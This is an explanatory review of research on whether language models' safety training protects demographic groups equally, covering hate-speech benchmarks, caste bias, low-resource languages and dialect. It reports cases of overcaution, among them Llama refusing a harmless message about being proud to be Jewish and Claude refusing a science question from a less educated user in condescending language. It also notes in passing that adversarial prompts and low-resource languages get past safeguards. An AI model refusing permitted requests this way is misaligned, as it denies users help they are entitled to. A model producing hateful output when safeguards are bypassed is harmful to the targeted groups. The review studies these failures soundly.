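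Training only on local harms, which are specific to a culture, reduced global harms by 77.8%, beating training only on global harms by a margin of 11.6%. Global examples also helped with local harms, but less. A developer with a limited budget therefore has reason to collect local failures first, since fixing them seems to carry over well to global ones.

These results, however, are broken down by language, not by demographic group. Hindi speakers include Brahmins and Dalits, Hindus and Muslims. A model's harmful output in Hindi could fall sharply overall while its harmful output about Dalits hardly fell. None of the studies above took all the steps needed to check for this: recording which group each failure targeted, retraining the model, and then testing it on new prompts about every group, with judges who can recognise the harm.

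## Are all groups equally protected from hateful and stereotyped output?

The simplest way to check whether safety training protects every target group is to ask finished models for hateful text about many groups and count how often they produce it. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) does this for 14 models, using MiJaBench, a set of 43,961 adversarial prompts about 16 minority groups. The English prompts cover 13 of the groups and the Portuguese prompts cover nine, with some overlap. The models tested are Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and 12 open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

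Each group has about 2,000 prompts in each language in which it is included. A language model wrote them, starting from hateful statements in existing datasets (ToxiGen for the English prompts). For Portuguese, the researchers used statements originally written in that language, because prejudiced statements often lose their meaning in translation. For example, an American racist slur about watermelon isn't insulting in Portuguese.

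Three language models judged each of the 615,454 responses by majority vote. A response that supplied the hateful content counted as a failure, even with a disclaimer. The majority verdict matched that of three human experts on 90.5% of the 2,112 responses the experts labelled, with little difference between the two languages. Mistakes spread evenly across groups would make the groups look more alike than they are, so they can't explain the gaps. But the paper gives the judges' accuracy by language and not by group, and the judges could distort the ranking if they overlooked more harm to one group than to another.

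### Large gaps between minority groups

Within a single model, the defence rate varied by up to 42 percentage points depending on the target group. The largest models defended Black people at least 15 points better than average, and people with physical disabilities 7 to 20 points worse. The models defended Mexicans well but Chinese people poorly, although both often face xenophobia. Brito and colleagues conclude that models have learned to protect particular groups rather than to reject hatred in general. They suspect that the best-protected groups are those most prominent in American public debate.

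The next table shows how many percentage points above or below the average the defence rate was for each group that appears in both languages.

| Target group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jews | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

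The order is similar in the two languages, but the gap between top and bottom shrinks from 20 points in English to 9 in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues suggest that models absorb the imbalances of English-language debate, because most safety training is in English, and apply them less strongly in other languages. However, the English and Portuguese statements came from different datasets, which may explain part of the difference.

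The same problem affects comparisons within a language. The prompts about each group were based on different statements, some much milder than others. One is only that Asian people are usually short. A model has less reason to refuse a mild statement, so a group whose statements happen to be mild will seem less protected. The researchers estimate that chance could shift each figure by at most 2.5 points, but that doesn't account for differences between the statements. To rule those out, they would have to put every group's name into the same prompts, as Chehbouni and colleagues did with 50 identity terms.

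MiJaBench also has no prompts about white people, men, Christians, straight people, or people without disabilities. It shows inequality among minorities, but can't show whether they fare worse than majorities. It has no harmless prompts either, as Brito and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that refused every request mentioning Black people would get a perfect defence rate for them.

### Does scale widen the gap?

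Brito and colleagues also claim that larger models protect groups less equally. Their clearest example is the Qwen-3 family:

| | Qwen-3-1.7B | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Average defence rate | 2% | 16% |
| Spread between groups (standard deviation) | 0.004 | 0.062 |
| Spread divided by average | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The spread grew about fifteenfold, but it only about doubled relative to the average. The smaller model failed almost every time for every group, and because its average was 2%, no group could be more than 2 points below it. Since 2% and 0.004 are rounded, the relative spread could have grown by a factor of anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.9.

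The result depends on dividing by the average defence rate. If we instead divide by the average failure rate, which fell from 98% to 84%, the spread grows about eighteenfold. The logarithm of the odds avoids this problem because it treats defences and failures symmetrically. On that scale, the spread rises from roughly 0.20 to 0.46, again slightly more than doubling. The gap in this family did widen, but by much less than in the raw figures.

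The larger model also had higher defence rates for the least protected groups, though the improvement was far smaller for disabled people than for Black people. Its rate was 31% for Black people, 8% for people with physical disabilities and 7% for people with mental disabilities, while the smaller model's rates were all close to 2%.

One small model did better than most of the large ones. Llama-3.2-1B had a defence rate of 36%, compared with 24% for Gemma-3-27B and 28% for GPT-4o mini, and its spread was 0.059, slightly below that of Qwen-3-32B. Size is hard to separate from training, because the four Llama models come from three releases and their safety training may differ. Brito and colleagues blame the training more than the size, and they retrained Llama-3.2-1B to see whether its protection could extend to a group left out of the new training data.

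### Hateful prompts without the adversarial rewriting

Al Hasan and Biswas also report that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, but most of their figures don't support this. They collected more than 7.1 million responses on four benchmarks. Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, labelled each response as a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful answer. The paper's text mentions 21 models, but its tables list 22.

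The group-by-group results come from ToxiGen, a dataset of 250,951 prompts about 13 groups. About half of the prompts are toxic. MiJaBench's English prompts are also based on ToxiGen, but Al Hasan and Biswas used the ToxiGen prompts without rewriting them to get past safeguards. The models rarely gave harmful answers, and in 18 of the 22, the harmful compliance rate was below 1% for every group. The next table shows the rates, in percent, for six of the models and six of the groups.

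| Model | Black people | Jews | Muslims | Women | Mental disability | Physical disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 3.00 | 3.69 | 3.95 | 4.58 | 8.99 | 3.95 |
| Jais-7B | 2.00 | 2.54 | 1.37 | 3.80 | 2.52 | 2.08 |
| Silma-9B | 2.91 | 2.69 | 2.20 | 3.65 | 3.14 | 2.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
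| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Airavata was the only model in which a disability group was clearly the worst protected. In DeepSeek-R1-7B, the two disability groups had the lowest harmful compliance rates of all 13 groups. Across the 21 models other than Airavata, harmful compliance averaged 0.36% for mental disability and 0.28% for physical disability, compared with 0.34% for all groups together and 0.47% for women.

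The two audits may still be compatible. Models might handle plain insults about disability as well as other insults, but their safeguards might fail more easily for disability than for other groups when a prompt is designed to get past them. Neither audit tests this directly.

Many of the differences in the table also come from a small number of responses. If about half of each group's prompts are toxic, the rates for Llama-3.1-8B correspond to about 19 harmful answers about women and four about Muslims, out of nearly 10,000 prompts for each group.

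Refusals of harmless prompts are far more common, so they provide stronger evidence of unequal treatment. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall, but 11.5% of those about Latinos and 16.3% of those about Jewish people. The older Llama-3-8B refused to answer a message whose writer said they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

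These refusals don't seem to have led to better protection. Llama-3.1-8B had its second-highest harmful compliance rate, as well as its highest over-refusal rate, on prompts about Jewish people. On the same assumption about the mix of prompts, it refused about 1,600 harmless prompts about Jewish people and gave about 18 harmful answers. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 3.3% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts and gave almost no harmful answers, so a model can avoid both problems on this benchmark.

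ToxiGen probably overstates how often users would meet such refusals. On BOLD, a benchmark of harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia, Llama-3.1-8B refused 0.5%. ToxiGen may also understate the risk of harmful answers. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of ToxiGen's toxic prompts, but to 29.7% of the 655 toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another of the four benchmarks. OR-Bench sorts its prompts by type of harm, not by target group, so we can't tell from those failures which groups fared worst.

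Al Hasan and Biswas describe refusal patterns as stable within a model family. That seems too strong for Llama, whose refusal rate on harmless ToxiGen prompts rose from 6.6% in Llama-2-7B to 17.1% in Llama-3-8B, then fell to 8.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. An audit of one version may be a poor guide to how the next will treat a group.

### When the mix of prompts creates the gap

A model's overall refusal rates can differ greatly between two groups even if it treats them identically. Suppose it refuses 60% of toxic prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they concern. If most of a benchmark's prompts about group A are toxic and most of those about group B are harmless, the model will refuse a larger share of the prompts about group A.

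| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic share of prompts | 80% | 20% |
| Overall refusal rate | 49% | 16% |
| Refusal rate with an equal mix | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Toxicity-adjusted refusal gap | +16.5 points | −16.5 points |

For group A, the overall rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% = 49%. To remove the effect of the mix, Al Hasan and Biswas take the model's refusal rates for toxic and harmless prompts about a group and weight them by the shares of toxic and harmless prompts in the whole benchmark. In the example, those shares are half and half, so both groups get an adjusted rate of 32.5%. The toxicity-adjusted refusal gap is the overall rate minus the adjusted rate:

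Δ = P(refusal | group) − [P(refusal | group, toxic) P(toxic) + P(refusal | group, harmless) P(harmless)].

This gap measures how much the mix of prompts raised or lowered a group's refusal rate, not how the model treats the group. However, the paper's results table describes positive values as over-protection. By that description, the model over-protects group A by 16.5 points and under-protects group B by the same amount, even though it treats them identically.

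The gap can also be zero when groups are treated unequally. Suppose the model refuses 70% of toxic prompts and 15% of harmless ones about group C, and half the prompts about group C are toxic. Its overall and adjusted refusal rates are both 42.5%, so the gap is zero, although the model is stricter about group C than about the other two groups. A better way to find unequal treatment is to compare the adjusted rates across groups or, better still, to compare refusal rates across groups separately for harmless and toxic prompts.

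In the audit, the gap was at most about 2 points, so the mix made little difference. The adjustment also can't correct for severity. If the toxic prompts about one group are cruder than those about another, a model may refuse them more often for that reason alone.

### Two judges, two answers

The choice of judge had a larger effect. Across models, the two judges' estimates of how often harmless prompts were refused had a correlation of 0.99, but their estimates of harmful compliance had a correlation of only 0.36. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate on ToxiGen was 0.11% with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge and 1.12% with Qwen-2.5-32B.

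That difference of about 1 point is six times the gap between the best-protected and worst-protected groups in the same model. The judges disagreed mostly about answers that gave partial help or added a disclaimer. If such answers are more common for some groups, a stricter judge could change the ranking of the groups as well as the overall rate.

Al Hasan and Biswas used Llama-3.3-70B as the judge for their main results. One of them checked 50 XSTest cases on which the judges had supposedly disagreed, and agreed with Llama-3.3-70B in 47 and with Qwen-2.5-32B in 41. Those counts add up to 88, which is impossible if the judges disagreed on all 50 cases. The paper also reports that the judges agreed perfectly on XSTest. The check is therefore weak evidence for preferring either judge. The over-refusal figures are much more trustworthy than the harmful compliance figures, and the small differences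 in harmful compliance between groups are the least trustworthy.

### Caste

ToxiGen's 13 groups are all minorities or women, so the second audit has no majority group either. Tests of caste bias do compare disadvantaged groups with dominant ones, usually Dalits with Brahmins, who are at the top of the caste hierarchy.

Khandelwal and colleagues' other results weaken the evidence from GPT-3.5 that developers had reduced American biases and neglected Indian ones. Across ten models, the average preference for the stereotype was 61% for caste, 66% for religion in India, 59% for American gender and 55% for American race. But GPT-2, an older model without safety fine-tuning, already preferred the stereotype in 62% of the caste sentences and only 45% of the race sentences, so safety fine-tuning can't have caused that difference. And LLaMA-2 7B preferred caste stereotypes less often (58%) than American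 gender stereotypes (65%).

More recent work on caste builds on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a widely used test of stereotyping. A typical BBQ question describes an old man and a younger man talking in a park, then asks which one has trouble remembering things. The text doesn't reveal the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". The benchmark covers nine social dimensions relevant to English speakers in the United States, according to Inspect Evals' *BBQ*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI tests.

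Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, took questions about age, gender, region, religion and socioeconomic status from BBQ and questions about caste from BharatBBQ, an Indian adaptation. For questions without enough information, they calculated each model's bias score as

*S* = (1 − *u*)(2*c* − 1),

where *u* is the share of "unknown" answers and *c* is the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype. If a model answers "unknown" 70% of the time and follows the stereotype in 80% of its other answers, its score is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. A score of 0 means no overall lean, and 1 means that the model always chooses the stereotype.

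When the questions named the groups openly, the eight open-weight models had an average score of only 0.05, but several scored much higher on caste. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.48 on caste but 0.08 overall. The overall score averages six dimensions, so caste alone contributes 0.08 (0.48 divided by 6), and the other five dimensions must roughly cancel out. OpenAI's open-weight models GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.41 and 0.39 on caste, with overall scores of 0.08 and 0.06.

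Part of the difference could come from the tests. BBQ has been public since about 2022, so developers have had years to train models on similar questions, while the caste questions are newer and come from different templates. The low scores on the other dimensions may therefore partly reflect practice with the format, but the caste scores still show a bias that the training did not remove.

Caste also had the highest bias score when the questions only hinted at a person's group, for example by mentioning the sacred thread that Brahmins wear. On these questions, open-weight models averaged 0.60 for caste, compared with 0.43 for socioeconomic status and 0.11 for religion. Two closed models showed less caste bias, with scores of 0.23 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.15 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When Vedula and colleagues added fairness instructions and five worked examples to the prompt, the open-weight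 models' scores fell close to zero on the other dimensions, but their caste score was still 0.23. Only ten people in India checked the hints used to produce these caste results.

Instructions also had limited success in *Sima AIunty* (2026), which asked models to judge possible marriage partners. Telling Llama to ignore caste reduced its preference for matches within the same caste, but the model still favoured partners from nearby castes over those from distant ones. The models were playing evaluators from traditional families, so some of the bias may have been faithful role-play, though this is a less convincing explanation for the bias that remained after Llama was told to ignore caste.

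Caste did not stand out in the Indian test *IndiCASA* (2025), where its scores were similar to those for socioeconomic status. Disability was consistently among the most biased categories, which is some further evidence that disabled people are weakly protected. Religion had relatively low scores, whereas in 2023 religion in India had the highest average of the four categories. Developers may have made progress on religion, but the studies used different models and methods. *IndiCASA* also found that Google's Gemma models often refused to respond to prompts that mentioned caste or religion directly. These refusals may keep stereotypes out of the output without protecting people who want to discuss caste discrimination.

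*Inspect India Evals* (2026) describes a newer testing framework with 13 Indian categories, including caste, region, linguistic group and tribal community. Its caste questions distinguish five groups, from Brahmins to Dalits, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues used two. Comparing only Brahmins with Dalits could miss stereotypes about people in the middle of the caste order.

### What developers publish

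Developers of leading models publish system cards, which describe a model and the tests it went through before release. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) both include a section on BBQ, but their summaries report bias only as part of a broader set of safety tests.

According to the July summary, Opus 5 performed comparably to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on tests of misuse, child safety, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. The September summary reports mixed results for Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Neither summary breaks these results down by target group.

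BBQ is useful for tracking stereotypes across releases, but even detailed BBQ results would answer only part of the question. Caste is not one of its dimensions, and a score for a whole dimension, such as religion, can hide differences between Muslims, Jews and Hindus. Brito and colleagues also point out that a model may pick the unbiased answer in a multiple-choice test and still write hateful text when asked. A system card could cover both test answers and written output by reporting the BBQ score, the harmful compliance rate and the over-refusal rate for each target group.

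### Languages with less safety data

Most of the results so far are for English. In many other languages, models refuse harmful requests less reliably, which matters for target groups because people often write about local minorities in a local language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of digital text and 43.9% in low-resource languages, which have little. One study described in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages, even when users were not trying to get around the safeguards.

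The evidence suggests that failure to recognise harm is only part of the problem in these languages. The study of 23 languages identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in high-resource languages. The same pattern distinguished them in low-resource languages, but harmful requests produced a weaker signal, which reached the level associated with refusal less often.

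*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of language and model, harmful prompts kept less than 10% of the refusal signal found in English, although the models seemed to represent what the prompts were about. If so, developers may be able to restore some protection by adjusting when a model refuses, without reteaching it the concept of harm in every language.

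A low rate of harmful answers can also mislead. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that most of the models tested understood Yoruba poorly, which made them look safer than they were. A model that replies with nonsense does no obvious harm, but it hasn't recognised the harmful request. Its rate of harmful answers could rise as its Yoruba improves, unless its safety training improves too.

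The language gap may be closing. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that recent models rarely gave harmful answers, and that language had no significant effect on how often any individual model did so. This conflicts with the fall in refusals across 23 languages, but the studies used different models, languages and prompts, so both results could be correct.

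These studies report results by language, not by target group within each language. Le Jeune and colleagues' stories give some reason to expect the gap to affect some groups more than others, since prompts in a language tended to produce more harmful associations about minorities in the places where it is spoken. Translated safety data may not help those minorities much. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that the newest multilingual safety filters, one of which covers 119 languages, rely substantially on machine translations of English examples. A filter trained on such data may recognise American insults translated into Hausa but miss the insults Hausa speakers use about their neighbours.

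## Do minority users get more refusals and worse answers?

When a model refuses harmless prompts about Jewish people, many of the users it refuses are probably Jewish. A model can also treat users differently because of their dialect, their name or what they have said about themselves, regardless of topic. Studies of this problem have found anything from large gaps to almost none.

### Early detoxification and African American English

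An early study, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), applied four methods of reducing toxic output to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One method fine-tuned the model on comments that people had labelled non-toxic. The other three intervened while the model generated text, without changing its training. One of these, PPLM, used a toxicity classifier to push the model away from toxic text at each step.

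The researchers measured the damage with perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is e^*L*, where *L* is the average of −log *p*, the penalty that pre-training reduces. In the earlier nurse example, the lowest possible average penalty of 0.33 gives a perplexity of about 1.4. If the model gives "she" and "he" equal probability, the perplexity is 2, the number of equally likely words it is choosing between.

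PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in mainstream English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". This means that the typical probability the model gave to the next word fell by about half for the mainstream tweets and by about three-quarters for the tweets that mentioned minorities. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on tweets in African American English (AAE) that had the same content as the mainstream ones.

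Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between tweets in African American English (AAE) and mainstream tweets. GPT-2's perplexity was originally about three times as high on the AAE tweets, but it was almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting of another method, GeDi. Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets with GPT-2's. The detoxified models did worse when the tweet was in AAE, mostly because they changed the subject.

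Xu and colleagues blame the toxicity labels. Crowdworkers who don't know AAE often mistake it for toxic language. Minorities are also the target of many comments that really are toxic, so words like "Muslim" are more common in comments labeled toxic. A method that steers a model away from those comments will also steer it away from AAE and these words. This explanation is plausible and resembles what Chehbouni's team found in Anthropic's preference data, but Xu and colleagues did not test it by correcting the labels and repeating the experiment.

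The figures of 2.1 and 4.3 come from a method that steers a model as it generates text, so they are not direct evidence about fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to have done less damage, since crowdworkers found text from the other three methods less fluent than the original GPT-2's, but not text from the fine-tuned model.

### Polite refusals in Llama 2

By 2023, developers were heavily training chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Chehbouni and colleagues tested how this training affected responses to harmless sentences containing names. They started from hateful statements in ToxiGen, which Meta had used to check Llama 2-Chat, and wrote harmless sentences that touched on the same stereotypes. For example, a statement about Arab terrorists on planes became an unfinished sentence about someone who "got into the plane to". Combining these sentences with 56 names produced 1,792 prompts. They gave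 each prompt three times to three sizes of Llama 2-Chat and to the older Llama 1, then labelled all 21,504 outputs by hand.

Harmful answers fell from 6% in Llama 1 to about 0% in Llama 2-Chat. Llama 1 never refused, but the newer models often did, especially when the name was Muslim.

| | 7B model | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, Muslim names | 22% | 27% | 40% |
| Refusals, White names | 2% | 4% | 26% |
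| Harmful refusals, Muslim names | 9% | 2% | 10% |
| Harmful refusals, White names | 0% | 0% | 6% |

The researchers separately counted harmful refusals, in which the model's explanation makes a harmful association that was not in the prompt. In one case, the smallest model was asked why DeAngelo doesn't like to live in the US. The prompt didn't mention a crime, but the model declined to glorify illegal activities, which it said included DeAngelo's decision to live abroad to avoid prosecution.

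Chehbouni and colleagues ran the outputs through the same type of toxicity classifier that Meta had used, and it gave every output a score of 0%. Harmful refusals are polite and often mention respect and inclusion. Readers can see the insult only by comparing the refusal with the prompt, or with the ordinary answer the model gave for John.

The gap in refusals between Muslim and White names was smallest in the largest model, at 14 points, compared with 20 and 23 points in the others. But the largest model refused more often for both groups, and the gap shrank because refusals rose more for White names.

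The test used only eight names for most groups, and the results varied by name. Llama 2-Chat refused more often for Mohammed and Fatima than for Jafar and Shaheen, so a different list of names could have produced a different gap. The labels also required judgement. An annotator with an East Asian background objected to an answer that made a man called Tanaka a ninja, while a North African annotator saw no problem with it. Because the test varied the target group, it is only indirect evidence about user groups.

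### Unequal gains across dialects and languages

Fine-tuning can widen the gap between user groups even while it helps all of them. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested nine models from two families at different stages of training. One test used transcripts of a word-guessing game that people played in American, Indian or Nigerian English. One player describes a secret word without using certain obvious clues. The transcript stops just before the other player guesses the word, and the model has to name it.

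Before fine-tuning, Mistral 7B got about 8% right in each variety of English. The table shows how many percentage points it gained when two teams trained it on good answers.

| Fine-tuned model | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +15.2 | +20.3 | +29.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +20.3 | +27.9 | +36.3 |

Indian speakers gained a little over half as much as Americans. Across the models, the gap between varieties of English grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points. The preference training that followed had much less effect. It significantly improved one model's accuracy in American English and did not significantly change another model's accuracy in any variety.

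Every group was better off after fine-tuning, so a developer who cares most about the worst-served users might reasonably accept the wider gap. It is also unclear how much of the gap fine-tuning created. The pre-trained models may already have understood American English better, but a model that gets only 8% right is too poor at the game to show a large difference between groups. The transcripts also came from different players, and the American ones may have been easier.

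Ryan and colleagues tested models on reading comprehension in Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. Most models improved in most of these languages, even though their developers had meant the training data to be in English. None got significantly worse in any of them, and Tülu 2 improved in all nine.

In a second test, models had to search a passage for the answer to a question, and the results seemed to depend on the training data. Tülu 2 improved in six of the nine languages. About 13% of its training examples were not in English, mostly because the data included conversations that ChatGPT users around the world had shared. Zephyr's training data was 99.9% English, and that model got significantly worse in six languages.

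All four chatbots got worse in Bengali on this second test, with losses ranging from 0.8% for Starling to 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat. Tülu's data contained only 71 Bengali examples, and Zephyr's contained none. Ryan and colleagues compared existing models without varying the data, so other differences between the models may have contributed to the results. But the results suggest that even a small share of examples in other languages can help speakers of those languages, and Tülu's performance in English did not suffer.

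Fine-tuning also brought the models' answers to survey questions about global issues closer to those of Americans, relative to those of people in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Starling's reward model scored the United States above 99.4% of other countries as an answer to questions such as which country has the best flag, but Starling itself did not pick up this ranking. Ryan and colleagues suggest that a reward model's bias has little effect on subjects that don't come up in training, so the reward models that score AAE less accurately may do most of their harm when the training prompts include AAE.

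### Stating an identity and writing in a dialect

Users seldom tell a chatbot their race, but the way they write may suggest it. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the effects of stated identity and dialect. They gave Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B about 2,200 unfinished sentences on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. Some versions of the request included a short bio, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no bio, and the instruction was written in African American English (AAE), Singlish (spoken in Singapore) or mainstream English.

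Qwen never refused. Gemma's refusal rates were as follows.

| Signal in the request | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Bio: Black man | 28.9% |
| Bio: White man | 20.7% |
| Bio: Singaporean man | 18.8% |
| No bio, instruction in AAE | 5.4% |
| No bio, instruction in mainstream English | 4.5% |
| No bio, instruction in Singlish | 0.8% |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that gets users past a model's safeguards, but the table doesn't support this for AAE. Gemma refused instructions in AAE slightly more often than instructions in mainstream English without a bio, so the drop from 28.9% to 5.4% comes mostly from leaving out the bio. Singlish may have had its own effect, since its refusal rate was lower than that of mainstream English.

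The difference between the bios is more worrying. Gemma's refusal rate was 8 points higher when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White, although the sentences were identical. About 98% of all refusals were "soft", meaning the model asked for the full prompt or more context. This is an understandable response to an unfinished sentence, and the user could probably get an answer by asking again. Having to ask again is still a quality-of-service harm if Black users face it more often, but it's a milder one than "refusal" suggests. Outright refusals were rare, and the White bio had the most, with 15 out of 2,201 compared with 7 for the Black bio.

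Haq and Saldías used only one wording for each bio and each dialect, so the results could partly reflect quirks of those sentences. They also wrote the dialect versions with help from a language model instead of collecting them from native speakers. When the models did answer, the answers differed very little between groups. The average differences in negativity and in how closely the answers matched Wikipedia were less than 0.02 on scales with a maximum of 1.

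### When a model "corrects" a user's English

A chatbot can answer every question from an AAE speaker and still serve them badly, for example by rewriting their draft in mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found mainstream continuations more predictable in all six of its models, and also examined how those models interpret AAE. The researchers used Gemini to translate 17,479 AAE tweets into mainstream English and back, then asked the models to label each version positive, negative or neutral.

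To exclude errors caused by translation, the researchers looked at tweets whose two AAE versions got the same label and whose back-translation native speakers had judged natural. Gemma-3 still gave the mainstream version a different label 13% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 48% of the time. A company that used such a model to sort complaints could misjudge how upset a customer is because of the customer's dialect.

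Gemma-3 was the only model that favoured AAE after a passage in AAE in the first test, but it may not be an exception. It chose AAE 63.4% of the time in that test and 42.9% in a later one on 2,000 tweets from the same collection. Phi-4's share barely changed, from 40.1% to 39.3%.

The study tested only models that developers had already fine-tuned, so it can't show whether fine-tuning caused the preference. Gemini wrote the mainstream versions, which may explain some of the difference in predictability, because machine-written text tends to be easy for language models to predict.

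The researchers then reduced the preference without retraining the models, using a technique called activation steering. It changes a model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes text:

1. They gave the model 7,000 pairs of AAE and mainstream texts and recorded its activations at each layer (each successive stage of processing). The average difference between the two versions gave a "dialect direction", *v*, for each layer.
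2. They disrupted the parts of a sentence that marked it as AAE, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. This identified the four layers where restoring them did most to make the model match the user's dialect.
3. While the model was running, they replaced the activations *h* in those layers with *h* + β*wv*. Here *w* gives more weight to the layers that matter most, and β sets the overall strength.

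Steering made the models choose the AAE continuation after an AAE passage 18 to 24 percentage points more often. A light form of fine-tuning on matching examples raised the rate by only 6 to 12 points. Steering changed the share of matching choices after a mainstream English passage by less than 3 points. The best steered model still failed to match AAE about a third of the time.

Three native AAE speakers compared steered and unsteered continuations without knowing which was which. They judged the steered text the better match for the dialect in 73% of cases, and the unsteered text in 10%. They were also less likely to find the steered text exaggerated. All three were members of the research team, so a test with outside judges would be more convincing. The paper also cites research in which Black users said they wanted to choose when a language model uses AAE, which supports making steering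 optional rather than the default.

### Small differences in ChatGPT

The main counter-evidence comes from OpenAI. Eloundou and colleagues took 1.1 million first messages from real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies as if the users had different names, typical of women or men and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. GPT-4o graded GPT-4o-mini's replies to a random sample of the messages on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity. Its grades showed no statistically significant differences by gender or race.

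The researchers also looked for harmful stereotypes. They showed GPT-4o two replies to the same message, without saying which user got which, and asked whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. Pairs that fit a stereotype can arise by chance. For example, a user might ask for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot picks each meaning half the time for everyone, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering in 25% of pairs, and the reverse happens in another 25%.

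The researchers therefore subtracted the reverse rate from the forward rate, which gives zero in this case. If women got the education answer 60% of the time and men 50%, the forward rate would be 30% and the reverse rate 20%, for a net rate of 10%.

By this measure, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in random chats for all six models. It was higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, the rate was above 2% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1% for the other models. The rate was also about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's stored memories as when it came from instructions the user wrote.

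OpenAI was testing its own products, and nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis on the same conversations, which are private. GPT-4o's ratings of stereotyping correlated with people's ratings at 0.86 for gender, but only 0.67 for comparisons of Black and white users and 0.34 for Hispanic and white users, so the low rates of racial stereotyping are less certain. Still, this is the only one of these studies to use a large sample of what people really ask a chatbot.

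### Less educated and non-native users

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) reports the largest gaps. It looked at education, nationality and command of English. The researchers put a short user bio before multiple-choice questions and compared the models' answers with their answers without one. One bio described Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village with "not much school there" and writes in broken English.

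The next table shows the percentage of science exam questions that each model answered correctly in one of their experiments.

| User's bio | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 67.4 | 94.1 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 77.0 | 94.8 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 74.3 | 91.7 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 66.0 | 69.3 |

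The three models behaved very differently. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, although it fell by 2 to 3 points for less educated users in another experiment with different bios. Llama 3 did much worse with every bio, including the highly educated American's, so the extra text itself may have lowered its accuracy. Claude 3 Opus did slightly worse for educated Iranians and somewhat worse for less educated Americans, but its accuracy fell by 26 points for less educated Iranians.

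Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no bio. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. Asked what type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do, Claude correctly answered nuclear when there was no bio, but told Alexei that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues reviewed Claude's refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of its responses to less educated users and less than 1% of those to highly educated users.

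Some of this effect may have come from Claude mistakenly role-playing the user. In several replies it wrote in broken English or talked about life in "my village", as if the bio described a character it was meant to play. The wording of the bios encouraged this, and the researchers acknowledge that the bios were caricatures and may have exaggerated the effect. The models are also old, dating from 2023 and 2024.

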